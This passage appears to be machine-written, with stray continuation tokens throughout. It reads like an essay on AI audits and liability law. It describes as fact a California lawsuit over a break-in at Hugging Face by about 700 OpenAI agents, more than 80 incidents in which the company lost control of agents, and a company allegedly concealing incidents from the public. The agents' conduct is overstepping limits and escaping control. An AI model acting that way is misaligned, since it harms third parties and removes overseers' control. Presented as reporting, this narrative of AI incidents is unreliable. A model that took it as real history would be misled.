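The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. An evaluator could help to design a company's controls and then assess them, or could agree to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment. Avani Desai's firm sells audits of this kind and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism seems right. Accountants have had to deal with the same problems.

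Auditors face a social dilemma too. Thorough work costs more and is more likely to upset the client, who chooses and pays the auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) describes this problem from the auditor's side and argues that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. No technical discovery will solve the problem, but a regulator could help by setting minimum qualifications or by choosing the auditor instead of letting the client do so.

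Desai mentions a new service, from the professional body for American accountants and a firm called AIUC, that combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents every quarter. Quarterly testing is much better than a single inspection, though models may still change between tests.

Even a perfect audit of each company would miss some conflicts, because each auditor works for one company and sees only that company's systems. Google's agents and OpenAI's agents could harm each other's users even if both companies had passed their audits. The accord's timetable does not include a joint test.

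### Seven hundred agents and one operator

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how liability works when many agents act together. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's agents. All the agents had one operator, so this was not a conflict between principals, and it is an easier case for the law than one involving several companies' agents would be.

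California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on existing law, namely the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community. It argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because the company knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so Bonta did not have to show which agent did what. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

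OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company has published technical and independent reports on the incident and says it has strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case.

OpenAI would have trouble blaming the agents. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. That helps to explain why Bonta emphasises foreseeability so heavily. Duball reports that a separate class action against OpenAI also argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

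The fines alone might be too small to change the behaviour of a company of OpenAI's size. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 of them as one violation each, or $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents in the July attack. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order, and these demands matter more than the fines.

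The lawsuit also depends on information that OpenAI controls. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

Now suppose the 700 agents had belonged to seven companies, 100 to each, and that no company's agents would have done much damage alone. Courts have some experience with this kind of problem. In 1948 California's highest court heard a case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them had hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which, so the court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance ruling against three paint companies that had promoted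 lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies were jointly responsible, although nobody had shown whose paint was in which house.

In both cases, every defendant had done something wrong. If all seven companies had taken reasonable care and the harm came only from the way their agents interacted, a court might hold none of them liable, which is the situation Critch worried about. If some had been careless, the victim would still need records showing which companies' agents took part.

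### Three reasons why law falls short

Law can fail to resolve a conflict because no rule covers it, because a rule exists but nobody with power wants to enforce it, or because nobody can check whether people are obeying. To tell these causes apart, imagine that the authorities could see everything the agents did and why.

| Problem | What a perfect instrument would change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
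| **Separate pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement** | Nothing, since it would only confirm that they had made no agreement | A rule |
| **Two pump agents comply with the AI Act and drain the reservoir** | Nothing, since both providers complied | A rule |
| **A company ignores the White House accord** | Little, since the accord has no penalties | The will to enforce |
| **A company has promised to monitor its models' alignment** | Auditors could say whether the monitoring works | A way to check |
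| **Several operators' agents cause damage, and some operators were careless** | A court could tell whose agents took part | A way to check |

Only the last two rows are clearly problems for technical research. Even with a method of checking for misalignment, someone would still have to decide how much of it an auditor should accept.

The law can also lack a rule because no one has a method for applying it. Legislators may hesitate to ban collusion between agents that never communicate if courts couldn't tell it from ordinary competition. A reliable test might persuade them to act, as Critch hoped. They might also find a rule that doesn't need such a test, as the Justice Department did when it restricted RealPage's data.

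A problem can seem to need better techniques when people actually lack the will to use existing legal powers. Outsiders don't know what happened in most of the 80 incidents in California's dispute with OpenAI, so parts of the dispute look like a measurement problem. But the company presumably has records of many of the incidents, and a judge can order it to hand them over.
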